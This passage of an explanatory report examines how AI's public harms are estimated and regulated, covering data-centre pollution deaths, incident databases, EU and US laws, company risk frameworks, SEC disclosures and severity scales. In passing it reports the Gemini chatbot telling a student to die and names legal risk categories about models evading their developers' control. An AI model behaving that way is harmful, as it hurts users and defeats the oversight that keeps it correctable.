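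Han and colleagues estimated that by 2030 the pollution could cost the US more than $20 billion a year, including the cost of about 1,300 early deaths. The total comes to about $15 million per death. US agencies typically value a statistical life at over $10 million, so most of the estimated cost is the dollar value assigned to deaths. Readers who disagree with that value can still use the number of deaths.

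The 2030 figure depends on a forecast of electricity demand, which could be badly wrong in either direction. The result also depends on which power plants the team assigns to data centres. Average emissions for the regional grid may be too low an estimate if a new data centre keeps an old coal plant open, and too high if the data centre leads a company to build a solar farm. COBRA is also a simplified tool for quick estimates.

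It is also unclear how much of the health impact comes from AI. The paper's subtitle first referred to the health impact of AI, and a later version changed this to data centres. The new wording is more accurate because data centres also store photographs and stream films, so an assessor has to estimate AI's share separately.

The main weakness is that nobody can check the estimate against actual deaths. If β is twice as high as it should be at such low concentrations, the estimate will also be about twice as high. The model can still show whether the toll is likely to be in the tens or the thousands, but not whether 1,300 is closer to the truth than 700.

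### Watching incident reports for outbreaks

Pollution models depend on decades of research into how fine particles affect people. No similar research exists for chatbots that encourage delusions, so the first sign of such a harm may be a cluster of news stories. Booth (2026), in *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms*, reports that Simon Mylius, a researcher at MIT FutureTech, is working on a framework that uses disease surveillance techniques to interpret incident data. He is working with the AI Incident Database and the AI governance group at Arcadia Impact, a non-profit.

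Disease surveillance works with incomplete reports all the time. Many people with flu never see a doctor, and health agencies can still spot an epidemic if the share who do stays about the same. The basic relation is:

reports = incidents × share of incidents reported

Reports of AI incidents rose by 50% a year from 2022 to 2024. Incidents themselves rose that fast only if the share reported stayed the same. If journalists became 50% more likely each year to cover an incident, the number of incidents didn't change. Daniel Atherton, an editor of the database, told Booth that greater media scrutiny explains part of the rise.

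Epidemiologists can estimate the missing cases by comparing two lists, a method called capture–recapture:

estimated total = (cases on list A × cases on list B) ÷ cases on both

If one database held 300 incidents of some type and another held 200, with 60 in both, the estimated total would be 1,000. The calculation assumes that appearing in one database doesn't make an incident more likely to appear in the other. This assumption is false for AI incident databases because they draw on the same news coverage. Famous incidents appear in both and obscure ones in neither, so the estimate would probably be too low.

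Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, gives a good example of a false outbreak. The database added 148 incidents between May and July 2026, and 15 of them come from Kosovo, a country of fewer than two million people. Kosovo accounts for 14 of the 25 incidents in the political influence category. An automatic alarm would have flagged this cluster immediately, but it exists partly because reports about fake videos around an election there led Atherton to search back through the local press.

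Dates cause a similar problem, because the same batch includes incidents from as early as 2020 that editors added while working through older reports. Charting incidents by date of entry would make these look like a surge in 2026. Charting by date of incident would avoid that, but would undercount the most recent months until the editors caught up.

Filling these gaps makes the database a better historical record but a worse measure of trends. Health agencies handle this conflict by having a fixed set of clinics report in the same way every week. The editors of an incident database could similarly search the same newspapers with the same terms each month and keep those results separate from other incidents they find.

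Reports also rarely include the number of people an incident harmed. MIT's incident tracker tries to address this by grouping incidents by scale, with thresholds at 1,000 and one million people harmed or exposed to risk. It recorded a sharp rise in 2024 in high-severity incidents that exposed over a million people to risk. However, people exposed to a risk are not necessarily harmed. For example, a fake video that a million people scrolled past may have misled very few of them.

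Surveillance is least useful for diffuse harm, which rarely produces an incident to report. Only five of the 148 new incidents are about employment, pricing or profiling. They include claims about software that scores job applicants and an AI-assisted round of layoffs.

A cluster of reports is therefore best treated as a reason to investigate. For example, reports about chatbots and delusions have risen. Researchers can use these reports to decide what to ask about in a survey, and the detection formula to calculate how many people to include.

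### What company data would change

Companies already hold some of the data these methods lack. Mileage would be the easiest to add. Teoh and colleagues want every operator of driverless cars to report miles by month and location, and whether a human was supervising. Researchers could then calculate crash rates for companies other than Waymo. Data centre operators could publish how much power each site uses and how long its generators run, which would replace several of the assumptions behind *The Unpaid Toll*.

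Records of what people do with a product are better evidence of exposure than guesses about what it could do. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used Anthropic's published data on the tasks people give its model Claude to separate occupations where people mostly hand work over to AI (automation) from those where they mostly work alongside it. Employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell in the occupations with mostly automated use. A one-standard-deviation rise in automation was associated with about 10% lower employment, and this association weakened with age. The team considers this its most direct evidence about how AI might be affecting jobs, but the usage data come from one company's users, who may not be typical.

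Meng and Chen also want data from employers, including whom they recruited, which departing workers they replaced and when they adopted AI. Even these records would leave some doubt about causes, because firms choose whether to adopt AI. A firm that buys AI tools because it is short of money may have cut hiring anyway.

A company could remove much of that doubt by releasing a product in stages and choosing the order at random. Many software companies already withhold new features from a random set of users. This can reveal harm to users but would miss most harm to everyone else. A teenager without an image editor can still appear in a classmate's fake picture, and a newspaper loses readers no matter which half of them sees AI summaries.

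To measure harm to bystanders or society, a company would have to delay its product's release in some whole schools, towns or regions. Comparing fifty towns gives much less statistical power than comparing the millions of people in them individually, because neighbours share the same newspapers and employers. If the product is beneficial, the delay also keeps those benefits from people, though they can often get a similar product from a rival. A company can publish its records years after launch, but it has to decide on a staged release beforehand, because later there may be no towns left without the product.

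## Which public harms companies must assess, and which they disclose

Few companies will give up sales by holding a product back from fifty towns to measure a harm that no law requires them to look for. Whether the law requires them to look depends heavily on the kind of harm. A driverless taxi might kill a cyclist, a stranger might use a chatbot to undress a woman in a photograph, or people might gradually stop believing real photographs as fakes multiply over several years. All three can harm people who never used the system, and no single law in force in December 2026 covers them all.

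### The four headings of the Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act places its heaviest duties on platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Article 34 of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2022/2065* (2022), as the Act is formally known, requires them to assess "systemic risks" every year, and again before they deploy any function likely to have a critical impact on those risks. The Act has no general definition of a systemic risk, as the DSA Observatory's *How has the DSA performed in protecting election integrity?* points out. It has a list instead, which Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)* reproduces in full:

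- the spread of illegal content;
- negative effects on fundamental rights, including dignity, privacy, media pluralism, non-discrimination and the rights of the child;
- negative effects on civic discourse, elections and public security;
- negative effects relating to gender-based violence, public health and minors, and serious harm to a person's physical or mental well-being.

The harm to the woman in the photograph comes under the second and fourth headings, and also under the first if the picture is illegal. The fall in trust comes under the third, which covers "any actual or foreseeable negative effects" on civic discourse, with no minimum number of victims or amount of loss. A company must assess all four headings, but it may put less work into a mild or improbable risk because the assessment has to be proportionate to severity and probability. The Act doesn't cover the taxi because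 it isn't an online platform.

A broad list doesn't guarantee a useful assessment. Liberties and EPD's *From First to Second Iteration* compares what the platforms wrote about civic discourse and elections in their first two rounds of published reports, and finds no substantive progress. The European Board for Digital Services, which brings together the national regulators, has also been cautious, limiting its first report on systemic risks to those that had already materialised. *Identifying and assessing systemic risks and mitigation measures* (2026) criticises this choice because the Act also covers foreseeable effects. The choice is particularly bad for slow harms, such as a fall in trust, because they have no clear start date. By the time a regulator is confident that such a harm has materialised, there may be no baseline left to measure it against.

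Enforcement has so far focused on harms that are easy to count. In May 2026 the Commission fined the shopping site Temu €200 million for failing to assess the risks from illegal products, two years after designating it. PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (2026) lists two other fines under the Act, one each for X and AliExpress, and doesn't link any of the three to civic discourse.

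### ChatGPT's first risk assessment

On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT a "very large online search engine", making it the first generative AI service to come under these duties. OpenAI had reported 159.1 million monthly users of ChatGPT's search function in the EU, more than Microsoft's Bing (119 million) but fewer than Google Search (364 million).

To count as a search engine under the Act, a service must in principle let people search the whole web. ChatGPT writes its own answers, so it was legally unclear whether it qualified. Months before the Commission's decision, Verfassungsblog's *Searching for Answers* (2026) argued that a service that synthesises answers still qualifies. The Commission agreed, and called ChatGPT a "hybrid service" because it responds to prompts partly by searching the web, according to Euronews' *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest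 digital safety rules* (2026).

OpenAI's new duties begin four months after the Commission notified it. PPC Land puts this at the end of December 2026, while Slaughter and May (2026), a law firm, puts it in January 2027. Either way, the first assessment is due within weeks. It must cover all four headings of Article 34, and for each one OpenAI has to consider whether and how the risk is affected by:

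- its recommender systems and other algorithms;
- its content moderation;
- its terms of use and how it enforces them;
- its advertising, which it introduced in Europe in August 2026;
- its handling of data.

OpenAI also has to consider regional and linguistic differences, so an assessment based only on English conversations would not be enough. It must then reduce the risks it finds, undergo an independent audit every year and keep its supporting documents for at least three years.

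Media pluralism is the most interesting item for diffuse harm. In *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) argue that the assessment should cover how ChatGPT's choice of sources affects publishers' visibility. OpenAI holds some of the data that a local newspaper would need to find out why its website visits have fallen. The designation gives approved outside researchers a right to request such data. AlgorithmWatch, a research and campaign group, is already using the same right to study whether Google's AI Overviews reduce clicks to news sites.

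It is less clear how much of ChatGPT the assessment has to cover. Many conversations involve no web search, including most requests for comfort or for help with an essay. Vermeulen and Lemoine see a case for treating the chat function as a "related system", which Article 34 would then cover. They also note that OpenAI could argue against this by citing the precedent of Snapchat, which the Commission designated for its social network and not for its messaging. If OpenAI reads its duty narrowly, the assessment could be thorough about citations and have almost nothing on emotional dependence.

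The Act lets a company withhold its report from the public until the auditors have finished, and the first platforms' reports came out more than a year after they were due.

### Serious incidents and systemic risk in the AI Act

The AI Act also uses the term "systemic risk", but more narrowly, for risks specific to the most capable general-purpose models. Such a risk must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of negative effects on public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale through the products companies build on the models. The Act presumes that a model is capable enough to qualify if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations.

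A fall in trust could meet the AI Act's definition of systemic risk, since it affects society as a whole. But the harm also has to come from a powerful model. The nudification apps that Li and colleagues traced ran on models such as Stable Diffusion, which took far less computing to train than the models the definition covers. Those apps therefore don't create a systemic risk under the Act, however many women they harm.

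A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, fills in the detail for developers of the largest models. Developers who sign it must always assess four named risks:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons;
- loss of human control over a model;
- cyberattacks;
- harmful manipulation, meaning the deliberate distortion of beliefs or behaviour on a large scale.

Developers must also consider whether their model poses any other systemic risk. The Code's examples include risks to public mental health, privacy and democratic processes, as well as intimate images made without consent. A developer can conclude that none of these is systemic for its model, in which case the detailed work stops. An unintended fall in trust belongs to this optional group because it is hard to call manipulation. The Code also has limited legal weight. The European Union's *Regulation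 (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, notes that following a code of practice doesn't create a legal presumption that a company has complied.

The Act's other important term is "serious incident". As DLA Piper (2025) summarises it, this is an incident or malfunction that leads, directly or indirectly, to any of the following:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
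- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

A single death is enough to meet this test, so it is far more sensitive to individual victims than the test for systemic risk. But it is almost useless for slow harms, because they involve no incident.

The definition also covers more incidents than companies must report. Article 73 requires reports only about "high-risk" systems, according to draft guidance from the European Commission (2025). A separate article covers serious incidents involving the largest general-purpose models. The cyclist's death meets the definition, but Article 73 doesn't apply to cars, which fall under EU vehicle law. The deepfake may well breach laws that protect fundamental rights, but an image editor isn't normally a high-risk system. When companies do have to report, they report to the authorities, not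 to the public.

The July amendments did not change either definition, but they delayed some of the Act's rules. The rules for high-risk uses listed in the Act, such as hiring, now start on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. Those for AI in regulated products start on 2 August 2028. The provisions that determine which systems are high-risk were also postponed, so Article 73 will probably have little effect before then. The fundamental-rights impact assessment was postponed too, and the EU's AI Office still has to write a questionnaire for it.

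The Act's ban on AI systems that make realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their explicit consent took effect sooner, on 2 December 2026. It applies to a provider if such images are the purpose of its system, or if they are a foreseeable and reproducible result and the provider lacks adequate safeguards. This is a gain for bystanders because a provider can't defend itself by pointing out that its users wanted the images.

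However, the ban covers only images that show intimate parts or sexual activity, and the amending regulation explicitly excludes partly nude images that don't reveal intimate parts. The ban probably wouldn't cover the pictures that X users had Grok make of Daisy Dixon in lingerie and in a bikini. The Digital Services Act's wider duty to assess gender-based violence still applies to those pictures, so the ban can't replace the assessment.

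### Fifty deaths or a billion dollars

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of "frontier" models, the largest by training computation. The largest developers must publish a framework for assessing and reducing "catastrophic risks". The term covers only harm from a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also have given expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded its developer's or user's control.

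None of the three examples qualifies. The taxi killed one person, the deepfake killed nobody, and trust isn't property.

The single-incident test also excludes large harms that are spread across many incidents. Under SB 53, an attack that killed 51 people at once would be a catastrophe. If a model's bad medical advice killed one person in each of 5,000 separate conversations, none of those deaths would count as a catastrophe, because no single incident had more than one victim. The law sets a lower bar for reporting "critical safety incidents", where a single injury is enough if it results from loss of control over a model, which doesn't include bad advice.

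New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version legislators passed in June 2025 set the threshold at 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Later amendments followed California's model, lowering the first figure to more than 50 people killed or seriously injured and keeping the dollar figure. New York gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, compared with California's usual 15 days, but the deadline applies only to harms the law covers.

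Neither law is meant to cover every harm from AI. California has separate laws on sexual deepfakes and companion chatbots, for example. But slow harms that are neither catastrophes nor offences against anyone in particular don't fit either kind of law.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI chose to assess

Companies can assess more harms than the law requires. In April 2025 Anthropic described an approach to harm with five dimensions: physical, psychological, economic, societal and individual autonomy. For each dimension, its staff consider factors such as how likely a harm is, how many people it affects, how long it lasts and whether it can be reversed. All three examples fit within this approach. The societal dimension explicitly includes harm to communities and institutions, so it covers a fall in trust, even though no California law would require companies to assess that.

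The approach doesn't set a level of societal harm at which Anthropic would hold back a model, which makes a broad list of harms easier to adopt. It guides decisions about usage policies, tests and monitoring, while a separate policy on catastrophic risks sets conditions for developing and releasing models.

OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, which governs its own release decisions, in the same month. The framework covers "severe harm", which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI tracks a risk closely only if it is also plausible, measurable, new compared with what was possible before, and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy.

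The dollar figure alone wouldn't rule out a diffuse harm, since a loss of $1,000 to each of 300 million people comes to $300 billion. The other criteria are the main reason such harms are excluded. A harm that builds up slowly is rarely instantaneous, is often reversible at first and, as the research on hiring shows, can be very hard to measure.

The previous version of the framework tracked persuasion, the category in which OpenAI had given GPT-4o its highest risk rating. The revision removed that category. OpenAI said it would address persuasion through its rules for model behavior, its ban on political campaigning with its products, and its investigations of misuse. Those measures can catch a campaign that breaks the rules, but they don't require OpenAI to measure how persuasive a model is before launch. Three months after the revision, the Code of Practice made harmful manipulation one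 of four risks that signatories must assess. OpenAI signed the Code, so it is now committed in Europe to assessing a risk similar to the one it had dropped.

| Test | Taxi kills a cyclist | Woman in a deepfake | Slow fall in trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital Services Act, Article 34 | No | Yes | Yes, as harm to civic discourse |
| AI Act, serious incident | Meets the definition, but cars are exempt from reporting | Perhaps, but image editors are rarely high-risk | No |
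| AI Act, systemic risk | No | Only as a mass harm from a powerful model | Possibly; the developer decides |
| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | No | No | No |
| Anthropic's dimensions | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI's severe harm | No | No | No |

### Whether to assess only severe, measurable harms

There is a reasonable case for the narrow approach, because a rule that can stop a release needs a test that a model can fail. A company can check before launch whether a model helps novices make a pathogen, but it can't check whether people will trust photographs less in five years. If the rule included such effects, either every model would pass or someone would have to guess.

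Safety teams also have limited attention, and one as small as Grok's can't do serious work on forty kinds of harm. The platforms' reports under the Digital Services Act give some support to this worry. Platforms must assess effects on civic discourse, but their two rounds of reports so far show little progress from one to the next.

Requiring companies to reduce harm to "civic discourse" also raises a free speech concern that hardly arises with nerve agents. To comply, a company must form a view on what healthy political debate looks like, and it may find it safest to suppress lawful opinions that officials dislike.

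This argument is weakest where it relies on what can be measured, because that depends partly on what companies choose to record and publish, such as the mileage of driverless cars. If a company could leave a harm out of its assessment whenever good data were lacking, it would have a reason not to collect any. A staged release could make some effects on whole towns measurable, but a company is likely to plan one only if its assessment already includes the harm.

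Severity has a similar problem, because the rating depends on whether the assessor counts each event separately or adds them up. The 5,000 deaths from bad advice are severe by any ordinary standard, but a threshold applied to each incident could miss them. Such a threshold is therefore a poor way to decide which harms matter, though it is a sensible way to define an emergency.

The free speech objection is stronger, though it applies mainly to the duty to reduce a harm. Measuring how often ChatGPT sends readers to news sites, for example, doesn't suppress anyone's opinion. A regulator could require such measurements and leave the remedy to legislators.

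The narrow approach seems right for rules that block a release, but not for deciding what a company has to look into. OpenAI had good reasons to doubt that a persuasion score could serve as a threshold for release, though these were weaker reasons to stop tracking persuasion in its framework.

### Testing company filings against 1,901 incidents

Another view is that companies don't need a list of public harms, because any harm that is bad enough will lead to a lawsuit, a fine or lost customers, and the company will have to warn its investors about it. Companies listed in the United States must describe their material risks, meaning those a reasonable investor would consider important, in filings with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the stock market regulator. They may be liable if they mislead investors. The share of large US companies that name AI as a material risk rose from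 12% in 2023 to 72% in 2025.

Allmendinger and colleagues tested whether these warnings cover the harms that occur. They matched their 9,001 incidents to 18,229 filings by the 328 companies that had provided or deployed the systems involved. Language models sorted both the incidents and the warnings into the same 24 types of risk. For the 1,901 incidents where a company had filed reports both before and after, the team checked whether the company had warned of the incident's type of risk beforehand, and whether it did so in its next filing.

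Two incidents from November 2024 involving Google's parent company, Alphabet, show how the matching works. In one, the Gemini chatbot told a student to die. Alphabet's filings already warned of that type of harm, so the team counted the incident as disclosed. In the other, changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news sites by 60–80%. No filing before or after mentioned a risk of that type, so the team counted it as missed.

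Half of the incidents (950) were of a type that the company did not disclose before or after the incident. For another 845, the company disclosed the type both before and after, and for 99 it did so only after. For the other seven, it disclosed the type before the incident but not after.

Disclosure varied widely by type of harm. Companies disclosed the relevant risk for 67% of system failures, which include errors, malfunctions and security breaches. They did so for 4 of the 169 incidents (2%) of social system harm, which is damage to the supply of information, to democratic processes or to the distribution of power. They disclosed the risk for none of the 65 incidents that harmed the supply of information, the category closest to the fall in trust.

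Companies missed 41% of the incidents that harmed individuals or organisations, 53% of those that harmed groups and 78% of those that harmed society. These figures don't separate users from bystanders. The kind of harm seems to matter more than the victim. Only 63 of the 169 social system harms fell on society as a whole, but companies missed nearly all of the other 106 too.

A company that warns of many risks will match some incidents by luck. To allow for this, the team shuffled the risk types among each company's incidents a thousand times and measured how often the company had already warned of the risk. Companies did only slightly better than chance on system failures, warning in advance of 62%, compared with 54% in the shuffled data. They did far worse than chance on social system harms, warning in advance of 1%, compared with 29%. That is about two advance warnings, when chance would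 have produced about 49.

Disclosure has improved quickly for other harms, but hardly at all for social system harms. The share of system failures that companies missed fell from 61% in 2016–19 to 19% in 2024–26. For incidents of discrimination or toxic content that affected groups or society, it fell from 85% before 2024 to 3% since. For social system harms, it fell from 99% to 96%, although companies wrote more about AI after ChatGPT's release.

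The 50% disclosed is an upper limit, because the method can match a general sentence about AI errors to a specific incident. Even with broader matching, which used seven types of risk instead of 24, companies missed 42%. Companies themselves reported fewer than 2% of the incidents.

Other limits are harder to correct for. OpenAI, TikTok, Anthropic and X didn't file with the SEC, although OpenAI is linked to more incidents than any company in the study except Alphabet. Five companies account for 76% of the matched incidents, so the results mostly describe a few very large firms. The study is particularly weak on deepfakes. Malicious use makes up 43% of all incidents but only 8% of the matched ones, largely because many reports don't name the company behind the tool, so most cases of women in deepfakes were excluded before anyone checked a filing.

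Even the 169 social system harms involve events a journalist could report, like the sudden fall in traffic to the Turkish sites. The study can't show how companies treat slower losses, though it would be surprising if they disclosed those more often.

### Why a harm nobody can sue over stays off the books

The SEC's test is a form of financial materiality, in which a company reports a risk if it matters to investors. Under impact materiality, a company should report harms to other people even when they cost the company nothing. The EU's sustainability reporting rules combine the two principles, an approach accountants call double materiality.

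Under financial materiality, a company's filings cover a harm only because of what it could cost the company. When a driver-assistance feature fails and someone dies, the family can sue, the regulator can order a recall and customers may go elsewhere. Tesla had warned of the risk involved before 93% of its incidents. A person who suffers discrimination or a breach of privacy often has a legal claim as well, and companies disclosed somewhat under half of those incidents. When people stop trusting photographs, no one has lost anything a court could return, because no one person owns the public's trust. Each person's loss is also small, and nobody can trace it to one company. The harm could be very large while the company's expected cost stays close to zero, so a filing that leaves it out is accurate.

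For 245 of the 383 disclosed incidents of AI failure, the matching warnings in the filings named only the company itself as the victim.

Company size also affects disclosure. Amazon and Apple had rarely warned investors of the relevant risk when their systems injured workers or failed users, even though those people can sue. One explanation is that a payout that would ruin a small firm is trivial to Amazon, so investors hear of a harm only if it would be expensive for that particular company.

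Allmendinger and colleagues saw what companies disclosed but not what the incidents cost, so they cannot rule out that some social system harms were expensive and companies failed to mention them. Companies' better record of disclosing discrimination and privacy harms suggests that social system harms go undisclosed mainly because they lack a claimant, but this comparison between categories is only indirect evidence.

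A harm that affects each person only slightly can still cost a company a lot of money. Facebook's face recognition had only a slight effect on each user in Illinois, but a state law lets people claim damages when a company collects their biometric data without consent. The users' joint lawsuit ended in a $650 million settlement, and Facebook shut the system down eight months after a court approved the settlement. The total was large because the law allowed damages for a small harm and there were many victims. Legislators could do the same for other diffuse harms that have identifiable victims, but it is hard to see how they could do it for a fall in trust, where the whole population would be the claimant.

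Impact materiality avoids the problem in principle, because a company would have to report the harm whether or not anyone could sue. In practice, none of the ten topics in the EU's sustainability standards specifically addresses AI. Allmendinger and colleagues cite early evidence suggesting that companies applying the standards are less likely to treat harm to communities as material than harm to workers or consumers. Companies still decide for themselves what is material, and they still have reasons to decide in their own favour.

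Allmendinger and colleagues favour a second route, in which public authorities turn the harm into a cost for the company. Under the Digital Services Act, the Commission can fine a very large platform up to 6% of its worldwide turnover, which is enough to matter to any investor. That power has existed since 2023 and covers harm to civic discourse. Yet companies disclosed the relevant risk for three of the 70 social system harms in the study since the start of 2024. Either they don't expect a fine for this kind of harm or they have been slow to adjust. Investors have little reason to worry until the Commission imposes one.

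## Severity scales that cover every kind of harm

A company that assesses its effect on civic discourse also has to decide how bad that effect would be. Several severity scales use the same levels to rate a death, a leaked medical record and a damaged election. They differ mainly in how they weigh serious harm to a few people against minor harm to many.

### Scale, scope and whether anyone can undo the harm

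The United Nations Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights (2011) tell companies to judge severity by "scale, scope and irremediable character". Scale is how grave the harm is for whoever suffers it, and scope is how many people suffer it. A harm is irremediable if nobody can return the victims to the position they were in before. Calling scale "depth" and scope "breadth" is clearer, because "large-scale" usually means "affecting many people", which is scope.

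The fake pictures of Daisy Dixon harmed one person deeply, and the harm is hard to undo because strangers may have kept copies. A chatbot that pads its answers does a very broad but very shallow harm by wasting seconds of millions of users' time. Nobody can give that time back, so a harm can be irremediable without being serious.

The Principles have no formula for combining the three components. They describe severity as relative to the company's other harms, because it is meant to help a company decide what to deal with first. A company should start with its most severe harms, or with those that delay would make irremediable. The second condition could raise the priority of a slow harm. For example, if AI summaries are driving a local newspaper out of business, the company that produces them has a reason to act before the newspaper closes, even if the newspaper's losses so far are modest.

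However, under the Principles, companies should understand "specific impacts on specific people", which is easier to do for bystanders than for a whole population. The Principles also don't allow a company to offset violations of some people's rights by promoting other people's.

### Five levels and ten kinds of harm

Two recent projects at MIT use a scale with fixed levels, with categories from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown. In *Adding Structure to AI Harm*, Hoffmann and Frase (2023) suggested ten categories, five tangible (such as injury and financial loss) and five intangible (such as loss of privacy and harm to democratic norms), but left severity and spread to later work. In *Scalable AI Incident Classification*, Mylius (2025) describes a severity scale built on those categories, but doesn't claim that a level means the same amount of harm in each one.

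MIT FutureTech, a research group, publishes the version with five levels. Four of its ten categories are:

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Privacy | Democratic norms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Negligible | At most minor injuries | Under $10,000 | At most a contained breach of basic data | At most minor violations |
| 2 Minor | Moderate to severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Identifiable data on up to 1,000 people | Election interference; widespread misinformation campaigns |
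| 3 Substantial | 1–99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Identifiable data on up to 1 million people | Systematic voter suppression; undermining of institutions |
| 4 Severe | Mass casualties, up to 1 million | $100 million to $10 billion | Over 1 million people, or collapse of privacy across a society | Breakdown of institutions; authoritarian takeover |
| 5 Catastrophic | Over 1 million deaths, or a threat to humanity's existence | $100 billion to over $10 trillion | Total surveillance state, or global loss of privacy | Global collapse of democracy, or authoritarian lock-in |

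MIT FutureTech told the experts who used this scale to apply the highest level that a risk reached in any category:

overall level = max(level₁, level₂, …, level₁₀)

This rule stops nine negligible ratings from diluting a severe one. But it also means a product with "substantial" harm in all ten categories rates no worse than a product with "substantial" harm in only one.

The relative weight of how badly people are harmed and how many are harmed differs by column. For physical harm, the first two levels depend on how badly people are hurt, and the higher levels depend mostly on how many. If "casualties" means deaths, a product that blinded 10,000 people and killed nobody would be rated as only "minor" harm.

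Financial loss is rated by its total, regardless of how many people share it. The French decorator's $850,000 loss counts as "minor". A billing error that took $20 from each of 10 million people would total $200 million and count as "severe", though few of them would be noticeably worse off. This column is the best suited to harm spread across many people, provided that someone adds up the losses.

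In the privacy column, levels 2 to 4 depend mainly on the number of people affected. If an assessor treats a digitally undressed photograph as a breach of privacy, Dixon's case is "minor" at most. The whole Grok episode would be "substantial" if it affected up to a million people and "severe" if it affected more. The published image counts are not enough to tell which. The levels in the column for democratic norms depend on how badly institutions are damaged, not on the number of people affected.

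The rating depends little on whether the harm can be undone. Only the environmental column ranks harms by reversibility at every level, from reversible damage to irreversible loss of habitat. The last column suggests permanence only at its highest level, with the term "lock-in".

### Rating single incidents with a language model

The MIT AI Incident Tracker applies these levels to past incidents. Its *How is AI harming us?* reports 1,600 classified incidents, all from the AI Incident Database.

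In the method Mylius described in 2025, a language model first reads the news reports on each incident, summarises them and lists the harms. It then rates severity in a separate request that includes only structured information about those harms. Mylius left out the reporters' commentary at this point because it had contributed to wrong classifications. But if the first step misses a harm, the second can't rate it. The tool also stores a short reason for each decision, so a person can check why an incident got its severity level.

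According to *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (2026), which analyses the tracker's data, each of the ten original categories has separate ratings for direct, indirect and inferred harm, making 30 ratings per incident. The distinction is useful for harm to society, which is often indirect. For instance, a fake video of a candidate is malicious content in itself and might later damage an election.

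The tracker now has 13 categories, though it still rates only single incidents. The three new categories, according to the MIT AI Incident Tracker's *Harm Taxonomy*, are psychological harm, epistemic harm (broadly, harm to what people know and believe) and child sexual exploitation and abuse.

The same page describes the tool's agreement with human experts as comparable to the agreement between two independent experts. That sounds reassuring, but human experts don't agree very well. In a pilot study, MIT AI Incident Tracker's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research each rated 10 incidents in 10 categories, which gave 100 pairs of ratings. The team measured agreement with quadratic weighted kappa:

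κ = 1 − Σ(i − j)²Oᵢⱼ ÷ Σ(i − j)²Eᵢⱼ

Here Oᵢⱼ is the share of cases in which one reviewer chose level *i* and the other chose level *j*, and Eᵢⱼ is the share expected by chance. The squared term makes a two-level disagreement count four times as much as a one-level disagreement. A score of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The reviewers' score was 0.31, which researchers conventionally label "fair" agreement.

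The reviewers may have agreed on most ratings despite the low kappa score. Most incidents cause no harm in most categories, and when one rating is that common, kappa can be low even if most ratings match. For example, if two reviewers each rate 94 of 100 items "negligible" and the other six "minor", and they agree on 92 items, kappa is only 0.29.

Several of the eight language models in the pilot matched or beat 0.31, the two reviewers' level of agreement with each other. But the team compared the models with the consensus that the reviewers reached after discussion. A reviewer would probably agree more with a consensus they had helped to write than with a colleague's first attempt, so 0.31 is a low standard for the models. The pilot also covered only the original ten categories, which leave out psychological and epistemic harm.

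Agreement also seems to be lowest for qualitative and intangible harms, which matter most when rating harm to society. Mylius's earlier spot-checks suggested that about 20% of incidents had a severity rating one or two levels away from a human's, more often in qualitative categories than in numerical ones. Hoffmann and Frase found a similar pattern among human annotators, who agreed most consistently about deaths and less about intangible harm. They thought reasonable people could disagree, for example, about whether a referee or the fans were harmed when an AI camera at a Scottish football match kept following the referee's bald head instead of the ball.

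Errors matter more when someone looks only at an incident's highest rating, which is one way to sort the list in the MIT AI Incident Tracker's *Incident View*. Suppose the model has an independent 2% chance of rating harm too high in each category. Across 13 categories, the chance of at least one inflated rating is 1 − 0.98¹³, or about 23%. A rating that is too low often doesn't affect the highest rating, because another category may set it. Using only the highest rating therefore tends to overstate severity, and adding categories makes this worse.

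### How 272 experts rated 24 risks

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) used the ten-category scale to rate possible future harm. It is a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and can then change their own answers. The 272 experts came from 37 countries, and 214 of them completed all three rounds between September and November 2025. They rated only the risks they knew about, so each risk was rated by between 34 and 163 experts.

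For each of 24 risks, an expert spread 100 points over the five levels to show how likely each level of harm was by 2030 in each of two scenarios. Under "business as usual", companies and governments add no new measures against AI risks, and under "pragmatic mitigations" they make cost-effective efforts.

The team turned the points into a mean severity between 1 and 5. One expert gave discrimination 70 points for "substantial" harm and 30 for "severe", which makes a mean of (70 × 3 + 30 × 4) ÷ 100 = 3.3. Another could reach 3.3 with 30 points each on "minor" and "substantial" and 20 each on "severe" and "catastrophic". The means are the same, but the second expert expects a one-in-five chance of catastrophe and the first expects none, so the chance of catastrophe needs reporting separately. The five risks with the highest means under business as usual were:

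| Risk | Mean severity | Chance of catastrophe (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9–26.4) |
| Competitive dynamics (an AI race) | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0–21.6) |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1–27.5) |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1–24.8) |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% (8.9–18.1) |

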